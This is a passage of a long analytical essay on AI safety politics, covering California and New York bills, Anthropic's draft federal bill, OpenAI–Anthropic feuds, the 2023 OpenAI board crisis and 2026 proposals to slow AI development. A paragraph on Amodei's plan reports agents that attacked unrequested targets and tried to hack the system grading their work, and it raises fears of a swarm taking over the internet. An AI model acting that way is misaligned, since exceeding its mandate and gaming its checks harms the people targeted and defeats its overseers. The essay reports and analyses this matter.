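SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped nearly everything that could have delayed or stopped a release. It also has much smaller penalties. For a model that took $500 million of computation to train, a first violation that caused harm could have cost the developer up to $50 million under SB 1047, compared with a limit of $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 does have some force, because a company that breaks its own published plan is breaking the law, but the company decides what the plan says.

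### Did the experts' dispute decide the outcome?

SB 53 helps test the reasons Newsom gave for his 2024 veto. He had objected to regulating models by size, yet SB 53 uses the same limit of 10^26 operations and also does not cover small models in dangerous settings. If the size limit was his real reason for the veto, the chance that he would sign a bill with the same limit a year later might be 15 percent, compared with 75 percent if his real concern was industry opposition. The likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of industry opposition, or about 7 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a crude limit is easier to accept when the law mostly requires paperwork. Raising the 15 percent to 40 percent to allow for this reduces the evidence to about 3 decibels, which still weakly favours industry opposition.

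Dario Amodei's account also points to industry opposition. In a post of December 2026, published in full by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), the head of Anthropic recalled that all the large AI companies hated SB 1047. Anthropic quickly concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large company would stay neutral. Amodei spent weeks on the bill, wrote alternative versions himself, tried to soften the other companies' opposition and finally telephoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. By his account, SB 53 had to meet the same condition, and its authors compromised until a large company other than Anthropic was at least neutral.

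Amodei has an interest in this account because it makes Anthropic look realistic, and he uses it to blame safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and helping to unite the opponents of regulation. But the fate of the audit clause supports his main point. Li's group had recommended outside evaluation, and in July 2025 SB 53 still required audits starting in 2030. Wiener removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final votes. If experts had been deciding the bill's contents, the clause should have survived. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualified for whistleblower protection. The experts' recommendations therefore helped only when they placed little burden on the companies.

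National politics is harder to separate from the industry's influence. Pelosi's opposition gave Newsom political cover within his own party. A personal rivalry, though not one between scientists, may also have played a part. Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might have to run against her daughter for it. But Pelosi was not among the eight members of Congress who signed the first letter, and they had no such motive, so the rivalry isn't needed to explain the opposition. By September 2025 the politics had changed. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and a Democratic governor with national ambitions had more to gain from acting where the Trump administration would not.

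Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if Li had stayed silent in 2024, because Ng, LeCun, Pelosi, three of the largest AI companies and their investors also opposed it. Li's opposition made the veto easier to defend, and her appointment gave her group a real part in writing the bill's replacement. If she had led the campaign for SB 1047, Newsom would have had more trouble presenting a veto as a defence of science, but the companies would have been just as opposed.

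### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill caused no public dispute between famous scientists comparable to the one over SB 1047. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

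Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for months and signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53. It no longer bans risky releases, its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, and it applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office within its financial regulator, so its law is slightly stronger than California's.

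Technology companies also lobbied against RAISE, and a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would try to defeat Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, in his run for Congress. About a week before Hochul signed the bill, Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. RAISE lost much the same provisions as SB 1047, even though no opponent of Li's standing led the case against it. This is fairly good evidence that an expert dispute wasn't necessary for that outcome. But the two cases aren't independent, because Hochul had SB 53 to copy, including whatever Li's group had contributed to it.

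### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could replace these state laws, which is known as preemption. Preemption has been the most contentious part of every recent attempt to regulate AI in Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committees and none had reached the House floor.

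Meanwhile Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices a confidential bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the bill would work. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the lab they were checking, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

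Safety advocates were furious, partly because the draft came from the company they expected to ask for the strictest rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause. Both bills would preempt SB 53, RAISE and a newer Illinois law, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's bill would set no standards for evaluators and would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm from blocking it, but not the harm from leaving it available.

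Hashim credits Anthropic for stronger provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. He attributes the weak provisions to Anthropic protecting itself after the Trump administration had targeted it. This is plausible, but commercial interest doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lobbying. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic broke with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

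Anthropic first defended the draft through a spokesperson, who called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, answered the critics point by point. Amodei returned to the subject in December.

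| Criticism | Cimino in October | Amodei in December |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overrides too much state law | Promised new wording that leaves states a larger role | Admitted that the text was too broad, and wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard |
| Evaluators need no licence | Wanted to make clear that states could help set standards for them | Backed mandatory audits by embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees |
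| Blocking a model is too hard | Defended the role of the courts, but said the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power | Argued that agencies that must justify themselves in court are often stricter |
| The damage threshold is too high | Said it was probably time to reconsider it | Made no new commitment |

The criticism therefore changed Anthropic's position most on state law and hardly at all on the courts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's reply and rejects the defence of the courts. He thinks the government needs to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Amodei answers that an agency with unlimited discretion may never develop a rigorous procedure and could end up approving more. That may be true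 of some agencies, but a slow, careful court is a poor safeguard if a dangerous model is already spreading.

The October concession is the clearest case here of an argument changing a proposal. Before the November elections could have influenced him, Cimino listed the criticisms he was answering and promised new wording for one of them. Calvin, Bullock and Mowshowitz are well known in AI policy but much less famous than Hinton or Li, so general fame doesn't explain their success. They could quote the clauses they objected to, and Anthropic had a reputation for safety to protect.

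The December position is harder to attribute. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that the Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress and expected to take control in January. Their victory made stronger federal rules more realistic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals were still received coolly outside Anthropic.

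Anthropic has promised a revision but has not carried it out. In a post reported by 凤凰网, Amodei said he had never read the leaked text because the company had not seriously tried to get it passed. He also wasn't sure that Anthropic would draft any more legislative language, and suggested that members of Congress might do better to write their own bills using ideas from an informal framework.

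## Disputes inside and between AI companies

Dario Amodei tried to bind an AI company to safety rules years before he took proposals to Congress. He worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, rose to vice president of research, and left after a long quarrel with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who still run the company. If the fourth prediction is right, personal rivalry should have its clearest effects inside companies, where a few executives or directors can settle a question.

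### The 2020 split at OpenAI

Before he left OpenAI, Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying, including that the safety team be able to veto new product releases. The journalist Kevin Roose reported this in The Atlantic in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Roose's article, says Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman to compromise. Another summary, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), says Amodei himself led the safety team and presents the veto as the demand that ended the talks. OpenAI refused, and because Amodei had asked in private, the proposal never reached even the first step of the adoption scale.

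Keach Hagey and Berber Jin had told the story differently that March in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. In their account, which doesn't mention a veto, Altman visited Amodei at home to persuade him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting to the board instead of to Altman, and ruled out working with Brockman.

| | Hagey and Jin | Roose |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money from governments in 2017 | Brockman suggested selling advanced AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei considered quitting | Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, devised a "Countries Plan", and Amodei protested by email that it would worsen an arms race |
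| Why Amodei stopped trusting Altman | Altman made promises to different people that Amodei thought incompatible | Altman gave Amodei an incomplete list of customers testing GPT-3 and, Amodei believed, misled him about a contract with Microsoft |
| Power and credit | Central: titles, publicity, and who could work on language models | Present, mainly as colleagues' suspicion that "safety" was a bid for control |
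| Amodei's last demand | A direct line to the board, and no Brockman | A veto over releases, among other conditions |

OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling any country artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work.

Hagey and Jin don't mention a veto, but that is only weak evidence that Amodei didn't ask for one. If he did ask, there might be a 60 percent chance that Roose would report it and a 40 percent chance that Hagey and Jin would leave it out. If he didn't, Roose might still report a veto 5 percent of the time, because people misremember, and Hagey and Jin would certainly not mention one. For a reader who starts at even odds, the two articles together multiply the odds by 0.60/0.05 × 0.40/1, or 4.8, which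 gives a probability of about 83 percent. That result is somewhat too precise, because the inputs are guesses and the reporters' sources probably overlap.

The two accounts of Amodei's terms are compatible. A veto for the safety team and a direct line to the board would both have let Amodei overrule or bypass Altman, so the safety proposal would also have transferred power to Amodei. An offer to give the veto to someone else would have shown whether Amodei cared more about safety or power, but neither account includes one.

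Other disputes were ordinary office politics. Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, the email to the board specified that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". At a later meeting, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of organising complaints to the board against him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. Altman has since said that he accused them only of "political behavior".

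Amodei's group had some informal power to stop things. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report in The Information, says that before training of GPT-3 began, the safety team worried the model might reach AGI, and that this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. In 2020 Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, blocked Altman's idea of letting the rapper Kanye West test GPT-3. But this power depended on persuasion, and it was weakening. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare something morally right "because of safety" as a shortcut to winning any argument, which infuriated people on other teams. This was boundary-work inside a single company, since giving the safety team authority over safety questions would also have given it authority over most product decisions.

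### The clause that Microsoft could block

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. When OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to protect this clause. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's report that Altman agreed, but that in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

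According to Roose's article, Amodei suspected that Altman had given the protection away, or never asked for it, and then lied about it. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute. Either way, OpenAI kept the promise in its charter, while Microsoft gained the power to block the most likely way of honouring it. Commercial interest is enough to explain this outcome, because few investors would put $1 billion into a company that might hand its work to a competitor, even if the company's executives got on well.

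Commercial interest probably also explains why OpenAI refused the veto. The company had just begun selling access to GPT-3 and would have been reluctant to let any staff team stop a product, though Altman's distrust of this particular team probably contributed.

The quarrel had a larger effect through the departures that followed. Amodei and six other leaders announced their resignations at a company meeting in December 2020 and founded Anthropic. The exit terms let them recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, then barred them from doing so for a year. Amodei planned a research laboratory of about 50 people and wrote that the ideal company would be 75 percent "public good" and 25 percent "market". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement. Unlike Tizard and Oppenheimer,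 who lost their influence when they lost their posts, Amodei built a competitor after losing the argument at OpenAI. However, the departures left OpenAI without its most forceful advocates of caution.

### What leaks and memoirs can establish

Nearly everything outsiders know about these events comes from people who took part in them. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI, their former employer, agreed not to disparage each other publicly, so the story reached the press mostly through anonymous interviews and leaked messages. Both companies were preparing to sell shares when the fullest accounts appeared in 2026. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's marketing presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and a story about founders who left on principle suits that strategy. People at OpenAI have an interest in discrediting that story, and some told Roose that the Amodeis were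 hungry for power and advertised their virtue.

Amodei publicly explained leaving OpenAI in a Bloomberg interview, summarised in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. He asked why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". Fortune (2025) repeats a claim from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that he and Daniela were harsher in private, describing Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

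Records from the time are better evidence than recollections, but they can be one-sided because someone chose to keep them. Amodei compiled more than 200 pages of notes about his concerns, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, and a person who keeps such a file is already building a case. Snow's account of the radar dispute is one-sided in the same way. Retelling also adds errors. 龙 and 量子位 summarise the same article by Roose, but one describes governments bidding at auction for rights to future AI and the other describes a contest for priority access.

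A claim is much stronger when people on both sides accept it. Hagey and Jin report that Altman promised Amodei in 2018 that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, while also telling those two that they could fire him. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed the second arrangement to The New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal. The evidence for that arrangement therefore does not depend on Amodei's notes.

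Personality is also too flexible as an explanation. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, recommends learning what motivates each chief executive to understand the companies' strategies and conflicts. This may help someone negotiating with them, but a reader who has decided that Altman wants power can use that motive to explain any decision he makes, even a decision to give up some power.

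### The 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board was a safety measure, because it had a duty to humanity rather than to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

One of the four was Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A month earlier, she and two co-authors had published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. They praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and suggested that ChatGPT's release had pushed other companies into "frantic corner-cutting". Altman complained to Toner that criticism from a director could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating it. He then tried to get her off the board. Toner says he lied to other directors to do so, including about what one of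 them, Tasha McCauley, thought of her. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

The trouble started before the quarrel over Toner's paper. Sutskever, who also voted to remove Altman, later testified that he had been considering it for at least a year. According to Hao's reporting, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, directors had already found Altman less than forthcoming on several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told colleagues that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Toner's paper may have affected when the directors acted, and Altman's response gave them another example of what worried them, but they would have had most of their case without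 the quarrel.

Early commentators treated the firing as a clash between speed and safety. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought that month's reporting strongly supported this theory. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board appointed, denied that any specific disagreement about safety lay behind the firing. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The two explanations overlap, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if they agree with every decision they know about.

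Altman's removal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors spoke briefly to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. News of the talks infuriated many employees, three people told Reuters. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

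The fourth prediction therefore needs a qualification. Four directors were able to dismiss Altman, and personal distrust clearly influenced them. They could not make the dismissal last, because OpenAI depended on its employees and on Microsoft's computers, and the board controlled neither. The directors had only their legal authority, unlike the National Institutes of Health in 1976, which could withhold grants.

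### What became of the board's oversight

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board as part of the settlement, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Tech Brew lists later losses: OpenAI became a for-profit entity and closed most of its safety teams.

OpenAI kept or strengthened some formal safeguards, however. In May 2024 it created a safety and security committee of directors. Altman sat on it at first but left that September, when the company made the committee independent and gave it the power to delay a release. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept legal control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to decide whether to oppose the restructuring, obtained a commitment that the committee could halt releases.

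OpenAI now has a release veto, five years after it refused to give Amodei one. The important difference is that directors hold it rather than employees. Directors are harder for a chief executive to fire, but they see less of the daily work and depend on the company for much of their information, as the old board complained. The Amodei–Altman rivalry doesn't explain the change well. Embarrassment over 2023 and the departures that followed probably helped bring about the committee. The attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring, so they are the most likely reason the veto became harder to withdraw.

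### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Most safety promises don't include a number, but OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

People close to the team told The New Yorker that its real share was 1 to 2 percent, often on older chips, according to gentic.news. That looks far below what was promised, but the wording of the promise makes the gap hard to measure. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, promises a team a fifth of them, and plans to deliver those 20,000 in equal steps over four years. After one year the team has 5,000. If the company now has 400,000 chips, the team's share is 1.25 percent, yet the company can still say it is on schedule. A reader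 who took the promise to cover a fifth of all the company's chips, including those added later, would think the team had received one-sixteenth of what it was promised.

Growth doesn't explain everything, because Leike had more direct evidence. He resigned in May 2024, a day after Sutskever announced his departure, and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Two weeks later Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he had made the complaint before joining, and it matches what other team members said.

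The simplest explanation for what happened to this promise is that any chips the team used couldn't be used to train new models or serve customers. The board crisis probably made matters worse. Sutskever had been the team's most powerful advocate, but after he voted to fire Altman and lost, he had little influence over how chips were allocated. The proposal had been *promised*, but only part of it was ever carried out.

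### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued over an older grievance. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and paid for much of its early work. In 2017, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, he demanded majority control. Sutskever objected that this could lead to an "AGI dictatorship". Musk left in early 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. His safety proposal amounted to asking a court to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission. The request was less convincing because he owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI himself.

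In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. Beauchamp would call this procedural closure. The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and both men can keep making the same claims as before.

In May 2025, a year before the verdict, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The company attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Musk's suit added to the pressure, and OpenAI had an obvious reason not to credit him. But a judge had already refused his request to block the restructuring that March, while the attorneys general could still oppose it.

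The suit added more to the historical record than to safety rules. Musk's lawyers obtained early emails, Brockman's private journal and Sutskever's sworn testimony about the 2023 firing. Much of this material would have stayed private without the feud between Musk and Altman. Witnesses under oath can still be mistaken or self-serving, but unlike anonymous sources, they face penalties for lying.

### The Pentagon's terms

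In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the US Department of Defense to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Officials answered that a private company shouldn't control how the military operates. According to Platformer, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to accept "all lawful use" of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic didn't, the department might use a Korean War–era law to force it to comply, or label it a "supply chain risk", a classification normally reserved for firms linked to hostile foreign governments.

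Amodei refused, and Hegseth applied the label. Within hours of the talks collapsing, Altman announced that OpenAI had signed its own agreement. DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, reprinted from The New York Times, reports that OpenAI employees asked whether their leaders had given in to the government. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but said he had been trying to calm the dispute.

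OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics pointed out that the contract allowed all lawful purposes, so its protections depended largely on what the law already permitted. A few days later, OpenAI and the department added explicit wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and that Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise". These insults were widely reported but don't explain much, because the Pentagon's demand started the dispute and OpenAI had a commercial reason to sign a contract no matter who ran Anthropic. Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, so the Pentagon would have had another supplier even if Altman had refused.

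Anthropic kept the limits it had proposed and lost the business, but it didn't get those limits imposed on the military. Customers were more supportive. By the following week, more than a million people a day were downloading Claude, and at least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic. Anthropic also sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures, although in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

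Anthropic's refusal did the Pentagon little harm because another company was available. But competition also gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its wording, since customers and employees could switch companies too.

### Faster releases and more promises

The launch of ChatGPT is the best evidence that rivalry speeds up releases. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for safety research. In mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people told Reuters, for *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), that Altman then ordered employees to rush out a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, though it had been considering a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

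If these sources are right, the rivalry brought ChatGPT's release forward by three or four months, a long time for anyone who wanted to test it further. The AI boom could still have happened without the rivalry, since OpenAI already had the model and a team working on an assistant. It is also unclear whether Altman was reacting to Amodei in particular or to competition in general, since a rumour about Google might have had the same effect. The result is still awkward for Anthropic. Toner and her co-authors later praised the company's restraint, but it did not slow OpenAI down, and news of the project Anthropic was holding back seems to have sped OpenAI up.

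Rivalry also gives companies a reason to advertise their caution. Fortune (2026) observed in February that the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic had moved from research and model capabilities towards competing claims about trust and safety. The immediate trigger was Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked the idea of advertisements in chatbots and which Altman called "deceptive". The companies had made more substantial promises earlier. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition may have encouraged these policies, but the British government had also asked the companies for them before its 2023 summit.

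The same competition later weakened some of these policies. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate protection in advance. Jared Kaplan, who had first suggested that Amodei's group start its own company, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Some employees disagreed, including Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies. He resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", as reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026).

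A calculation suggests which safety promises competing labs will make and keep. Suppose a promise brings a lab $100 million in extra business, keeping it costs $300 million, and getting caught breaking it costs $500 million. The lab loses $200 million if it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise, it gains an average of 100 − 500q million dollars, where q is the chance of getting caught. When q is 10 percent, the lab does best to make the promise and break it, for an expected gain of $50 million. When q is above 20 percent, it does best to promise nothing.

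If keeping the promise costs only $50 million, the lab gains $50 million by keeping it, which is better than breaking it whenever q is above 10 percent. Under these assumptions, competition leads companies to make promises that they keep only when doing so is cheap and outsiders have a fair chance of checking. A promise about a research team's share of the chips was expensive to keep and outsiders could hardly check it, while anyone can see whether a chatbot shows advertisements.

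The lab in this example cares only about money, but not everyone who runs a lab does. Anthropic gave up a military contract without knowing that its app would become more popular. The calculation still helps explain why Amodei's support for embedded evaluators matters more than another pledge would, because outsiders with an employee's access could raise q for promises that nobody else can check.

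## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Altman, his rival since they worked together at OpenAI, promised within days that OpenAI would take the same step. Neither man had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic |
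| 9 September | His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees with him in public |
| By 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan, and Altman promises embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 29 September | The White House unveils a voluntary safety accord with six companies |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that it has begun giving evaluators access |
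| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a yardstick for shared limits |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second plan, and hours later Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies to Pachocki |

### The resignation and the replies

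Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and he left the industry altogether.

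Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His statement about the missing plan is better evidence than his estimate, which nobody can check, because he was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer.

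In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he admitted that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. But he thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

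According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", and Musk was among those who said AI development needed to slow down. But Musk argued that competitors could judge a new model better than officials. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to leaving control of AI with a few firms.

Some industry leaders had been sympathetic for months. In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing a system that might escape human control. The following month, Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else joined it. Both men held these opinions before Coxon resigned, but the resignation made the subject harder to avoid.

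The agreement did not extend to regulation. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift over regulation by 16 September. Altman wanted American rules and a US-China pact, and said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had complained in January that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from investing in AI. Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier labs train on, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

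### The White House's version

Fifteen days after calling fears about AI a hoax, Trump hosted the signing of a safety accord, but he did not endorse slowing down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

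Other events that day suggest the same priorities. Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

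Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord extended a mild form of outside evaluation to companies that had not offered Amodei's version. It also gave Altman an easier promise to keep. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said it was meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took this as a sign of retreat from the stronger commitment. A government can therefore weaken a proposal by endorsing a softer version of it, even if nobody argues against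 the original.

### How far each part of the plan has got

Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators inside each lab, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. For clarity, this section follows five parts of the plan separately, because the second step combines agreements among labs with government rules, and the limit on self-improving AI appears at more than one level.

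| Part | Furthest step by early December 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Carried out at Anthropic, agreed in a narrower form at OpenAI | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published an assessment from inside Anthropic |
| Common standards among labs | Promised | The accord's signatories agreed to develop standards, but they share no limit on capabilities |
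| Government rules | Endorsed at the federal level | Amodei has outlined a law, and a few states already require some risk disclosures |
| Agreements with rival states | Promised, for one small measure | The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Limit on AI that improves itself | Promised by Anthropic alone | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |

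Competition law is an obstacle to common standards, because competitors that agree to release products more slowly may be breaking it. Amodei therefore said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, since sharing a testing method is much less legally risky than agreeing on a release date.

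Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, that testing models before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The analogy is weak on verification, because inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can tell what a company's software is doing.

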